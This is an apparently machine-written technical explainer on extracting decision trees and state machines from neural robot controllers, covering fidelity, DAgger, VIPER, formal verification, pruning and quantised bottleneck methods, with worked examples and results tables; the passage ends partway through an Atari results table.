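# Extracting State Machines and Decision Trees from Neural Robot Controllers

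## What does it mean to extract a state machine or a decision tree from a neural controller?

A robot controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. In many robots it is now a neural network, a large formula whose numerical settings come from automated training, so no engineer wrote down the rule it follows. Extraction means building a much simpler controller that imitates the network's choices. This is usually either a decision tree, which is a chain of yes/no tests on sensor values that ends in an action, or a finite-state machine, which is a short list of states with fixed rules for moving between them. People then read the simpler controller, run it in place of the network, or try to prove things about it.

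People extract state machines and decision trees from neural controllers because they distrust the networks. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes learned robot controllers as hard to interpret, unreliable in situations unlike their training, and vulnerable to inputs that an attacker has altered. Craven and Shavlik's earlier paper, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, deals with classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into categories. Its goal is to use a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that sorts the inputs as the network does. A controller is harder to imitate than a classifier because each of its outputs changes the next input it receives.

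### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. The robot senses, the controller computes an action, the motors carry it out, the world changes, and the robot senses again. In the robot air-hockey task in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026), the loop runs fifty times a second.

*Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) builds such a loop for five drones, one leader and four followers. Each follower carries a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances all around it. Onboard software turns the scan into a list of nearby drones and obstacles, and estimates the drone's own velocity and orientation. A neural network takes these values and outputs the next velocity. The drone's new position is its old position plus velocity times the time step, and the next scan from there is slightly different. Choi,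 Ko and colleagues left the drone's position out of the network's inputs so that training could not tie the network's responses to coordinates on one map.

A policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses (and remembers) into an action. Choi and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm runs the policy in a simulator and adjusts the network to collect more reward. An episode is one run of the task, the horizon H is the number of decisions in it, and the return is its total reward.

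A memoryless policy reacts only to the current observation. It is a function a = π(o), where o is the observation and a is the action. It works well if one observation contains everything that matters, but often it does not, because of noisy sensors, delays or missing data (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026, *Hidden States as Value Gradients*). In air hockey, for example, the puck sometimes vanishes from the robot's view, and the current reading then contains nothing about where it went. A recurrent policy handles this with a hidden state h, a list of numbers that it carries from step to step. At each step it first updates the hidden state, h ← δ(h, o), and then computes the action from it, a = π(h). Training shapes both functions, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of the numbers in h.

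### One small task, as a tree and as a machine

Take an invented example, a wheeled robot that must reach a target without bumping into its neighbours. It has a forward sensor covering a cone of 120 degrees, and it always knows the direction of its target. At each step it can drive forward, turn left or turn right, and every turn has the same size. Three tests are enough for a decision tree:

1. Is a neighbour within 0.5 m inside the sensing cone? If yes, turn right. If no, go to test 2.
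2. Does the target lie more than 10 degrees to the left? If yes, turn left. If no, go to test 3.
3. Does the target lie more than 10 degrees to the right? If yes, turn right. If no, drive forward.

Each test compares one sensed quantity with a cutoff, which splits the space of possible readings in two. *MAVIPER* (2022), a paper on extracting trees for several interacting agents, defines a decision tree policy this way. The three tests divide the space into four regions, and every reading falls into exactly one of them.

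This tree fails when a neighbour stands still between the robot and its target. The robot turns right until the neighbour drops out of the sensing cone. The way now looks clear and the target lies to the left, so the robot turns left. This brings the neighbour back into the cone, and the robot keeps turning right and left forever.

A Moore machine can fix the fault. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) defines one by a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of observations, an action for each state, and a table that gives the next state for each state and observation. Here is one that has three states, each named after its action, and starts in FORWARD.

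| Current state | Neighbour close | Clear, target left | Clear, target right | Clear, target ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORWARD | RIGHT | LEFT | RIGHT | FORWARD |
| LEFT | RIGHT | LEFT | RIGHT | FORWARD |
| RIGHT | RIGHT | **FORWARD** | RIGHT | FORWARD |

At each step the robot finds the cell for its current state and observation, moves to the state given there and performs that state's action. Only the bold cell differs from the tree. A robot that has just turned right, and now has a clear view with the target on its left, drives one step forward before it turns back, so each swing carries it a little further past the neighbour.

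The bold cell also shows which form suits which network. A tree of this kind maps the current reading to an action, as a memoryless policy does. A recurrent policy can give different actions for the same reading, depending on what came before, which no tree over the current reading can do. One could add earlier readings to the tree's inputs, but the number of possible tests grows with each past step included.

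A task often requires only a few distinct memory states. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a robot that receives one early cue telling it which of two ways to grasp an object and which of two ways to place it. The robot must distinguish four combinations until the grasp, two between the grasp and the placement, and none afterward. Four memory states are therefore enough, whatever the size of the network's hidden state. Koul and colleagues similarly suppose that a network's continuous memory often represents a few discrete concepts, though they acknowledge that some recurrent policies will have no compact finite version.

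In Amnesia, one of their test environments, the current observation suffices. In Blind, observations carry no useful information, so the policy has to count steps. Tracker requires both observation and memory. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, call a state a decision point if the next state depends on the observation. All three states in the table above are decision points, while a machine that only counts steps has none.

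### Terms for comparing the two controllers

To extract a state machine or a decision tree from a neural controller is to build one that imitates the trained controller. The controller is called the original, and the extracted model is called the surrogate. A tree that a designer trains directly on the task has no original, so it is not a surrogate. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes the two approaches, counting 34 works that build surrogates and 54 that learn a readable policy from the start. Of the 34, 17 use decision trees, and only one of those focuses on several agents.

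Fidelity is the share of tested decisions on which surrogate and original choose the same action. Craven and Shavlik measured it as a percentage of test examples, which is enough for a classifier, but for a controller the figure depends on which situations are tested. A state distribution is how often each situation occurs while a given policy is running. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, compute it by averaging each situation's probability over the H decisions in a run. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, points out that fidelity can be measured on the original's distribution, on the surrogate's, or on a hand-picked set of interesting states, and that the results will generally differ.

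In the wheeled robot example, suppose the original is a recurrent network that behaves exactly like the three-state machine, and the surrogate is the tree. They disagree only in the bold cell. When the original controls the robot, that situation might come up in 2 percent of decisions, so fidelity on the original's states is 98 percent. When the tree controls the robot, a robot stuck behind a neighbour is in that situation at every other step, so fidelity on those states is 50 percent.

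A certificate is a proof or computed bound that a stated property holds for a stated controller in a stated model of the world. It may no longer hold if any of the three changes. Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree never loses a simplified game of Pong, but their model assumes no friction, perfectly elastic bounces and a ball whose vertical speed stays above a minimum. Such proofs are easier for trees because a tree's action is constant within each region of the state space. If the motion is also linear, standard solvers can check the property as a set of linear inequalities.

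Model checking is an automatic search through every reachable state of a finite model to decide whether a property holds, or with what probability. If the property fails, the search can return a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the property. Suppose we round the wheeled robot's position to 100 cells and its heading to 12 directions, and fix one neighbour and the target in place. The robot then has 1,200 possible states with the tree and 3,600 with the machine, because we also have to track which of its three states the machine is in. If we checked whether the robot always reaches its target, the model checker would find the tree's endless swing between right and left. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish model checking from falsification, which searches for a violating run without covering every state, so finding no violation doesn't prove that the property holds.

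### Three purposes

People extract a state machine or decision tree to explain the neural controller, replace it or certify it, and what counts as a good match between the two depends on the purpose.

A surrogate meant to explain a network that will keep controlling the robot must choose the same actions as the network in the situations the network meets, regardless of the return the surrogate earns. Bewley, following Zhou's earlier work on classifiers, considers it a bad result if the surrogate outperforms the network, because the improvement may hide faults the user needs to find. The surrogate must also be small enough for a person to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a person can trace any single decision through a deep tree and still be unable to work out by hand what the tree will do.

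If the tree will replace the network as the robot's controller, its return matters more than its fidelity to the network. The network is only a teacher, which engineers can discard once the tree is trained. Disagreements between the two are harmless if the robot still completes the task, and some may be improvements. High fidelity on the states the network visits doesn't guarantee a high return, because the tree may reach states the network never visited and fail there.

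Engineers can certify a surrogate whether it replaces the network or the network keeps running. If the surrogate runs on the robot, the certificate covers the running controller, and the surrogate needs only a good return. If the network keeps running, engineers must also show that the certified property transfers to the network. High average fidelity is not enough for this, because one different action in a rare situation can cause a collision. The surrogate must match the network in every situation on which the property depends, and Bewley doubts that proofs about an extracted tree carry over to its network when the two meet different states.

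### Many robots at once

A robot swarm is a group of many robots that act on local sensing, with no central command. Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, traced the approach to social insects and described large numbers of relatively simple robots. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* loosens the condition that the robots be simple, so their abilities need only be limited relative to the size and layout of the group. Often every robot runs a copy of one network, as in *VariAntNet* (2025), where the robots have no memory and so cannot tell their neighbours apart or track them. Extraction then yields a single tree that every robot can run.

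Reading that tree does not reveal what the team will do. When a dozen of the wheeled robots are packed close together, each with its target on the far side of the group, they jam. The tree lets a robot drive forward only if its target is ahead and its cone is empty, but whenever one of these robots faces its target, a neighbour is in the cone. Robots in the middle spin on the spot, those on the rim spin or swing back and forth, and none drives forward. This jam is a collective state, meaning that it arises only because several robots act on one another. Liu, Werfel and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives*, study robots with a similar rule, which head for a goal and stop driving when a neighbour enters a 120-degree cone. Without randomness in their headings, these robots get stuck in small clusters.

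Crowding can change a team's collective state even when the designers' objective stays the same. Bektas, Alsina and Rulands (2025), in *Emergent interactions lead to collective frustration in robotic matter*, simulated particles on a line, each with its own network and a penalty for collisions. The particles all ended up moving the same way at low density but split into two opposing streams at high density. The state distribution in a team therefore depends on how many robots there are and which controllers they all run. The number of joint situations also grows with each added robot. Five wheeled robots with 1,200 situations each have about 2.5 quadrillion, far more than a model checker can visit one by one.

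## How is a neural controller turned into a decision tree?

The basic method is to run the network, record each observation with the action the network outputs, and fit a decision tree to these pairs.

### Growing a tree from recorded decisions

The record is a table with one row per decision. For the wheeled robot of the previous section, a row would hold the distance to the nearest neighbour in the sensing cone, the direction of the target, and the action. Real records are larger. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) builds trees for a simulated drone team from 100,000 rows, each with a 50-number observation.

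The usual fitting algorithm is CART (classification and regression trees), which dates from 1984. CART starts with all the rows in one group. It tries every test of the form "is this quantity at most this cutoff?" and keeps the one that splits the rows into the two groups with the most uniform actions. It then repeats the search inside each new group. The search is greedy, meaning that CART picks each test for its immediate effect and never revises it.

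Gini impurity is a common measure of uniformity. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, write it as 1 − Σₖ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of the group's rows with action k. A group with only one action has an impurity of 0.

Suppose a memoryless network controls the wheeled robot, and in 100 recorded decisions it drove forward 50 times, turned right 30 times and turned left 20 times. The impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62. One possible test is whether a neighbour stood within 0.5 m. The network turned right in all 25 decisions where one did, so that group has an impurity of 0. The other 75 decisions were 50 forward, 20 left and 5 right, with an impurity of 0.48. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.36, so the test reduces impurity by 0.26. If no other test reduces it more, CART puts this one at the top of the tree. It then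 splits the 75 decisions by the direction of the target. This takes two more tests, after which every group holds a single action, and the result is the three-test tree from the previous section.

Counting wrong actions would be a simpler criterion, but it misses useful tests. Suppose a group has 80 forward rows and 20 left rows, so the best single action is forward, which is wrong in 20 rows. A test splits the group into 50 rows that are all forward and 50 rows with 30 forward and 20 left. Forward is still the best action in both halves and is still wrong in 20 rows, so the test scores zero, even though it has narrowed down where the left turns are. Gini impurity, by contrast, falls from 0.32 to 0.24. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* that if every available test leaves the best action unchanged in both groups,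 all of them score zero and the choice is arbitrary.

CART stops splitting a group of rows when they all have the same action, or when the tree reaches a limit on its depth or number of leaves (the end points that carry the actions). If the rows in a leaf have different actions, the leaf takes the most common one. A tree of depth 15 can have up to 32,767 tests, but the drone trees use only about 1,800 at that depth and about 4,200 at depth 20. Some leaves will give different actions from the network unless it is converted exactly, which usually produces a far larger tree.

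### Why the network's own runs are not enough

Fitting a tree only to data from the network's own runs is called behaviour cloning. A competent controller visits a narrow range of states, so the tree's first mistake may take the robot to a state unlike any in the training data. The tree's action there is more or less arbitrary.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw this in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator, a simple linear controller, often got stuck against obstacles. More recordings of the planner did not help, because the planner never got stuck.

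They also give a bound on how bad the drift can get. Let each decision cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost over an episode of H decisions. Let ε be the share of decisions on which imitator and expert differ, measured on the expert's state distribution. Then

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + H²ε.

The bound contains H² because one error can affect all the steps after it. At each step the imitator makes an error with probability about ε. After an error at step t, it may fail to recover for the remaining H − t steps and lose up to 1 at each. Adding ε(H − t) over all the steps gives about H²ε/2, which is within the bound. If a drone makes 1,000 decisions per flight and the tree has 99.9 percent fidelity on the network's states, H²ε is 1,000. That is the most any controller could lose in that flight, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is a worst case, but in some known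 problems the extra loss does grow with the square of H.

Later theory weakens this conclusion for discrete actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that experiments favouring interaction with the expert typically do not isolate the effect of the loss, the formula that scores errors during training. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites work in which changing the loss removes the penalty for long horizons. But a small tree, such as one with 16 leaves, often cannot represent the network's policy, so its error does not shrink to zero however long the record is.

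Researchers still use plain behaviour cloning. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted trees to 1,000 episodes of each network's runs. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the trees kept 81.8, 55.0 and 45.6 percent of the return of three networks trained with different algorithms. The tree that kept 45.6 percent agreed with its network on 78 percent of the states from the network's runs. A logistic regression, which picks actions from weighted sums of the readings, agreed on only 73 percent but earned almost twice the network's return. No tree in this experiment learned from its own runs, so we can't tell from it how much of the lost return came from drift and how much from the limits of the trees.

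### Labelling the states that the tree visits

The remedy is to let the tree control the robot and record what the network would have done in the states that the tree reaches. Ross and colleagues call this DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Run the network, record its observations and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Run the latest tree and record the states it reaches.
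3. Label each of those states with the action that the network chooses there.
4. Add the new rows to all the earlier ones and fit a new tree to everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keep the tree that does best in validation.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the effect as a gradual shift of the training data toward the states that the learner's own behaviour produces. The method suits neural controllers well because a network can label millions of states quickly, which a human expert cannot do. However, it requires letting flawed early trees control the robot, which is harmless in a simulator but could crash a real drone. As a compromise, Ross and colleagues allow the expert to make a share of the decisions that shrinks each round.

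DAgger was tested in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert and one lap of training data per round. After 15 rounds the imitator no longer fell off the track. An imitator trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries from mistakes.

DAgger also has a better bound. Let u be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the best achievable error on the pooled states. One of the policies that DAgger produces then satisfies

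J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + uHε + a constant.

If the network can recover from any one error within a few steps, u is small. With u = 5, H = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the term uHε is 5, compared with 1,000 for behaviour cloning. If one wrong action can end the run, as in a drone collision, u can be as large as H, and the term is then proportional to H² again.

This guarantee doesn't strictly cover trees. The proof requires a learning algorithm whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight, and Bastani and colleagues note that no algorithm offers this for decision trees. DAgger with CART is therefore a heuristic, though it works well in practice. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) extracted about 40,000 small policies from networks, including trees of 4 to 128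 nodes. DAgger gave higher returns than behaviour cloning on classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and on simulated walking and running robots in MuJoCo. The small policies almost always matched their networks on classic control, but on average they fell short on the MuJoCo robots and on Atari games, even with the best extraction method.

### VIPER

DAgger counts every disagreement equally, although some matter far more than others. In 2018 Bastani and colleagues introduced VIPER, a version of DAgger that weights each state by how much reward a wrong action there could lose. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward if the robot takes action a in state s and the network makes every decision after that. Let V(s) be the total reward when the network also chooses the action in s. The weight of the state is V(s) − min Q(s, a), the difference in reward between the network's choice and the worst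 available action.

Here is how it would work for the wheeled robot, with invented numbers:

| State | Q(forward) | Q(left) | Q(right) | Network's action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 9.0 | 8.9 | 8.8 | forward | 9.0 − 8.8 = 0.2 |
| Neighbour just ahead | −1.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 | right | 8.5 − (−1.5) = 10.0 |

Suppose the pool holds 980 open-floor rows with a total weight of 196, and 20 near-collision rows, where a neighbour is just ahead, with a total weight of 200. Before each fit, VIPER draws a new training set from the pool with probability proportional to the weights, so near-collisions go from 2 percent of the data to about half. A tree that is wrong in all 20 near-collisions and nowhere else has 98 percent fidelity on the pooled states but a weighted error of 200. A tree that is wrong only in 100 open-floor rows has 90 percent fidelity and a weighted error of 20. The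 second tree therefore scores better under VIPER's weighting, because it makes more mistakes but causes no collisions.

The rest of the loop follows DAgger. In each round, VIPER runs episodes with the latest tree, labels the states the tree visits with the network's actions, adds them to the pool, resamples the pool and fits a new tree with CART. At the end it returns the best tree from all the rounds. MAVIPER extends the loop to several agents.

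Bastani and colleagues justify the weight with an exact identity. The return a tree loses relative to the network equals H times the average of V(s) − Q(s, a), where a is the tree's action and the average is over the tree's own state distribution. The loss therefore depends on how bad the tree's disagreements with the network are, and counting them can mislead. They show this with a corridor where the largest reward, H, lies down a side passage near the left end, the left end itself gives no reward, and the right end gives slightly less than H. The best policy goes left and turns into the passage. A policy that always goes left differs from it in only one state but earns nothing, while one that always goes right differs in every state except the last and earns almost the full reward.

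VIPER's weight is still crude. In the table, when a neighbour is just ahead, turning left loses 1.0 and driving forward loses 10.0, but VIPER gives the row a weight of 10.0 either way. Li and colleagues replaced the weight with a splitting rule that uses how much each action loses. They also trained only on the network's own runs, because DAgger's extra rows include states that the network might never reach, and these rows still affect the tree's structure. Their trees kept more return than behaviour cloning did on control tasks, a commercial fighting game and a driving simulator. However, a tree fitted purely to these losses needs more nodes to fit the same data, so they added a penalty for any disagreement with the network.

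VIPER also needs Q-values, which many training algorithms never compute. When they are missing, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. A state then gets a large weight if the network almost never takes some action there, so the weight reflects the network's confidence rather than a measured loss of reward. The weighting may matter little for small trees. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, found that plain DAgger performed about as well as VIPER for trees of that size.

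### What Bastani and colleagues verified

VIPER's purpose was verification, and Bastani and colleagues tried it on three problems.

For the Atari game Pong, they gave the tree positions and speeds instead of images. A tree of 769 nodes, counting both tests and leaves, earned the maximum score of 21, as the network did. Plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. They then computed the tree's robustness, meaning how far the readings can shift from a given state before the action changes. This took under three seconds for each of five random states. They also trained a separate network and checked it with Reluplex, a verification tool for neural networks. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Robustness at five states does not show that the tree always wins, which they could not prove without a model of how the game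 moves.

Bastani and colleagues therefore built the simplified Pong described in the previous section, where the player only has to keep the ball from getting past the paddle. VIPER extracted a tree of 31 nodes that never lost in 50 test games. However, a solver called Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it. The network handled that case correctly, so the fault came from the extraction. The researchers repaired the tree by adding one test at the top. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the player never loses.

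The remaining problem was cart-pole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. A tree with a single test earned the full return. Bastani and colleagues used Z3 to prove that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and in a linear approximation of the physics. They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles back to upright after a small push, but neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable. They proved stability for a different tree, which they extracted from a classical controller with stability guarantees, not from a neural network. The result is nevertheless often cited as a success of extraction from neural networks.

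### Continuous actions

In the Pong and cart-pole safety experiments, each action came from a short list. Many robots need a number instead, such as a force or a velocity. CART can handle this by giving each leaf the average of its recorded actions, but a tree with 128 leaves can then output at most 128 different values.

Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, extracted a decision tree of depth 7 from a network with two layers of 256 units. The network balanced a cart-pole by applying a continuous force between −3 and 3. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, as the network had.

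The network pushes gently when the pole is almost upright, while the tree jumps between fixed forces. Suppose the network's force is four times the pole's tilt measure, and two neighbouring leaves cover tilts from −0.1 to 0 and from 0 to 0.1. If the recorded rows are spread evenly, the leaves output about −0.2 and 0.2. At a tilt of 0.01, the network pushes with a force of 0.04 and the tree with 0.2, five times as hard. The pole swings past upright, the reading crosses into the other leaf, and the tree pushes back just as hard. Al-Tamari and Kadour observed this rapid switching, known as chattering, and also found that the pole kept swinging permanently between two angles on either side of upright.

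The tree and the network have the same average return because the task gives a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up. Al-Tamari and Kadour acknowledge that the chattering could wear out the motors on real hardware. They suggest smoothing the output with a filter but have not tested one, and they do not report the chattering frequency. They also describe the bounded swing as mathematical proof of stability, but fifty simulated episodes are good evidence rather than a proof.

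One partial fix is to put a linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed number, as Bastani and colleagues did for their stable cart-pole tree. The output then varies smoothly within a leaf, but it can still jump at the border between leaves, and the formulas make the tree harder to read. Jumps would also affect the drone followers that Choi and colleagues trained, whose network outputs a velocity. If a tree with fixed outputs replaced that network, it would switch between set velocities, and each switch would change what the neighbouring drones sense.

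Continuous actions also make drift worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error of behaviour cloning can grow exponentially with the horizon, and that longer demonstrations do not prevent this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* concludes that a better learning procedure is not enough on its own, and one of its remedies is to collect more varied data. Al-Tamari and Kadour similarly added random noise to the network's actions while recording. The noise pushed the pole close to falling, so their record shows how the network recovers.

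### Depth, features and pruning

The tree size needed depends mostly on the task. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, measured the return of trees of many sizes. Four leaves were enough for near-optimal cart-pole balancing and 16 for a pendulum. When the pole started hanging down and the cart had to swing it up first, the tree needed 64 to 128 leaves.

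Simulated walking robots need far more leaves. Ringer and Tokic extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves for ten tasks, and on most tasks the trees roughly matched the networks. On LunarLander the tree did better, with a return of 233 against the network's 149, perhaps because the network had fitted its training conditions too closely. But on the two-legged Walker2d the return fell from 3,917 to 1,815, and on HalfCheetah, a running robot, it fell from 8,898 to 5,023, or 56 percent of the original. Bastani and colleagues had kept 96 percent of their network's return on HalfCheetah with a tree of almost 4,900 leaves (9,757 nodes). Their network was weaker, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that more leaves would help.

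Better inputs can reduce the number of leaves a tree needs. An ordinary test looks at one quantity, so it can only cut the space of readings parallel to an axis. Whether a pole is about to fall depends on its angle and its speed together, so the boundary between "push left" and "push right" is slanted. An ordinary tree has to approximate that boundary in steps, using many tests. Al-Tamari and Kadour gave their tree an extra input, the angle plus a constant times the angular velocity, so one test can make the slanted cut. They credit this input with keeping the depth down to 7. The extraction method in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* lets each test combine several quantities, but this makes the tests harder to read.

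The shape of the tree also affects its performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compares extracted trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests. Trees grown one branch at a time, wherever a split was useful, came closer to the network's return than full symmetrical trees with the same number of tests, as long as they had enough tests.

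Pruning shrinks a tree after extraction. Merging two neighbouring leaves with the same action is the safest step because it leaves the behaviour unchanged. Engineers can also cut everything below a certain depth, or end branches at nodes whose impurity is already low. Ringer and Tokic added a method that runs the tree, counts how often each node is visited, removes the least visited nodes, and measures the return again. If the return has dropped by more than a set tolerance, the method undoes the cut and tries half as many nodes.

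This method did best on most of the tasks tested, and on cart-pole it cut the tree from eight leaves to six without lowering the return. For a lunar lander with continuous thrust, the average return was 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 137.9 with 116 leaves and 206.4 with 32 leaves. Returns varied by about 90 to 170 points between episodes, so part of the drop at 116 leaves and the recovery at 32 may be chance.

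The return must be measured again after every cut, because a rarely visited branch may be the one that prevents a crash. Even then, an average over test episodes can miss a rare accident, and any certificate obtained before pruning no longer applies. Pruning for return can also lower the tree's fidelity to the neural controller unnoticed.

The number of leaves is only a rough guide to readability. Kohler and colleagues measured it by the time needed to compute one action and the size of the whole policy written out as a program. Trees computed actions faster than small networks because each decision follows only one branch, but a small network could have a shorter program than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

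### Extracting a tree or training one directly

Engineers who only need a readable controller can skip the network and train a tree directly on the task. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) argues that this avoids losing information during extraction, because people read the trained policy itself. This tree does not approximate a network, so it cannot explain one already in use.

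Training a tree directly is awkward because reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by small adjustments, and a yes/no test doesn't change gradually. Marton and colleagues keep the yes/no tests when the tree acts but use a smooth approximation to compute the adjustments. Vos and Verwer start from a single leaf, run the policy for 10,000 steps, work out which actions should become more likely, and fit a new tree to the corrected action probabilities. If the new tree scores no better on their training objective, they keep the old one.

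The results below come from two papers. The extracted trees in Marton and colleagues' paper have depth 8, and all trees in Vos and Verwer's paper have at most 16 leaves. Higher values are better in every row.

| Task | Extracted tree | Directly trained tree | Network behind the extracted tree | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, continuous force | −854 | −323 | −191 | Marton and colleagues |
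| Lunar lander | −150 | −57 | 241 | Marton and colleagues |
| Acrobot (two-link arm) | −75 | −80 | −72 | Marton and colleagues |
| Pendulum, two forces | −207 | −628 | −154 | Vos and Verwer |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 grid | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.84 | Vos and Verwer |
| Tiger and antelope (pursuit game) | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | Vos and Verwer |

The two pendulum rows show opposite results. Marton and colleagues' directly trained trees did much better than extracted ones, and averaged about 50 nodes across all their experiments, against 292 for extracted trees. Vos and Verwer found that extracted trees did better on a pendulum with only two possible forces. The type of action probably matters, since an extracted tree can copy a choice between two forces but has to approximate the continuous force that Marton and colleagues used. The papers also used different training algorithms, so neither result shows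 which approach is better in general.

How well extraction works depends heavily on how good the network is. In the pursuit game, the network had learned little and the extracted tree did little better, while training a tree directly solved the task. On the Frozen Lake grid, the network was good and extraction worked well. Across 17 tasks, Vos and Verwer found that extraction and direct training performed about equally on average.

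A tree trained directly on a task can still reveal something about neural networks trained on the same task when both fail in the same way. Marton and colleagues trained a tree to reach a goal in a small grid world without stepping into lava. It succeeded every time, but its tests showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, and ignored where the goal was. When they moved the goal and the lava, both the tree and the neural networks trained on the same task got stuck. They retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random positions, and it learned to look for the goal.

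## How is a state machine extracted from a controller that has memory?

A recurrent controller keeps its memory in a hidden state, so its surrogate is usually a state machine rather than a decision tree. Extracting the machine requires identifying the states it needs and filling in its table of next states.

Some methods read the hidden state while the network runs. Others use only the network's input observations and output actions. Both produce a table like the one for the wheeled robot, and both have to handle cells that no recorded run reached.

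### Rounding the hidden state inside the network

In the 1990s researchers extracted state machines from networks that recognise strings of symbols. They typically divided the space of hidden states into a grid or clusters and treated each cell or cluster as one state. Koul and colleagues object that a machine built this way is only a separate stand-in for the network. They instead added a step inside the network that rounds the hidden states, so they could retrain the rounded network if its score dropped.

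Their tool is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Each unit in the middle layer can only take the value −1, 0 or +1. If E is the part before the middle layer and D the part after it, the output for an input x is

b(x) = D(round(E(x))).

Rounding makes training difficult because a small change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged, so the training algorithm gets no signal about which way to adjust. Koul and colleagues compute the adjustments as if the rounding step passed its input through unchanged. They also replace the usual squashing function, tanh(x), with 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x). Its slope at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so inputs near zero all come out close to zero, and the units can learn to use the middle value.

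The whole method, called quantised bottleneck insertion, works as follows:

1. Run the trained network and record its hidden states and its observation features, which are the numbers it computes from each raw observation.
2. Train one autoencoder on the hidden states and another on the features.
3. Insert both into the network, so that every hidden state and every feature list passes through a three-valued code.
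4. If the score has dropped, fine-tune the altered network on the original's recorded runs.
5. Run the altered network and record each step as a state code, an observation code, the next state code and the action.
6. Enter these steps in a table with one row per state code and one column per observation code.
7. Minimise the table by merging rows and columns.

In step 4, the altered network learns to reproduce the probability the original network gives each action. Training it to copy only the chosen action was much less stable. For the Atari games, the recordings in step 1 also included random actions, which produced more varied data for the autoencoders.

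A code of 64 three-valued units has 3⁶⁴ (about 3 × 10³⁰) possible values, but the network uses very few of them. In one Pong experiment, it used 373.

Minimisation merges states that produce the same actions for every sequence of observations. It can start by grouping all states with the same action. It then splits any group in which two states lead to different groups after the same observation, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. Each remaining group becomes one state. Koul and colleagues also merge observation codes that have the same effect in every state.

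### What the extracted game machines looked like

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on Amnesia, Blind and Tracker, the three environments described earlier, where the smallest correct machine was known. They recovered that machine in 11 of 12 experiments. In the other, a Tracker network with small codes scored 98 percent, and its machine kept 50 states when 10 were enough.

The result was similar for a network that had to accept strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. With 16 units for the hidden state, the method found 316 codes, which minimisation reduced to the correct four states. With 8 units it found 192 codes, but minimisation left 115 states, and 4 percent of the answers were wrong. Rounding too coarsely can therefore make the final machine larger, because the errors look like extra behaviour.

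Nobody knew the correct state machine for any of the six Atari games. For each game, the table gives the version that scored best, or the one with the smallest machine if several tied.

| Game | Original's score | Machine's score | States before minimising | States after | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
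| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
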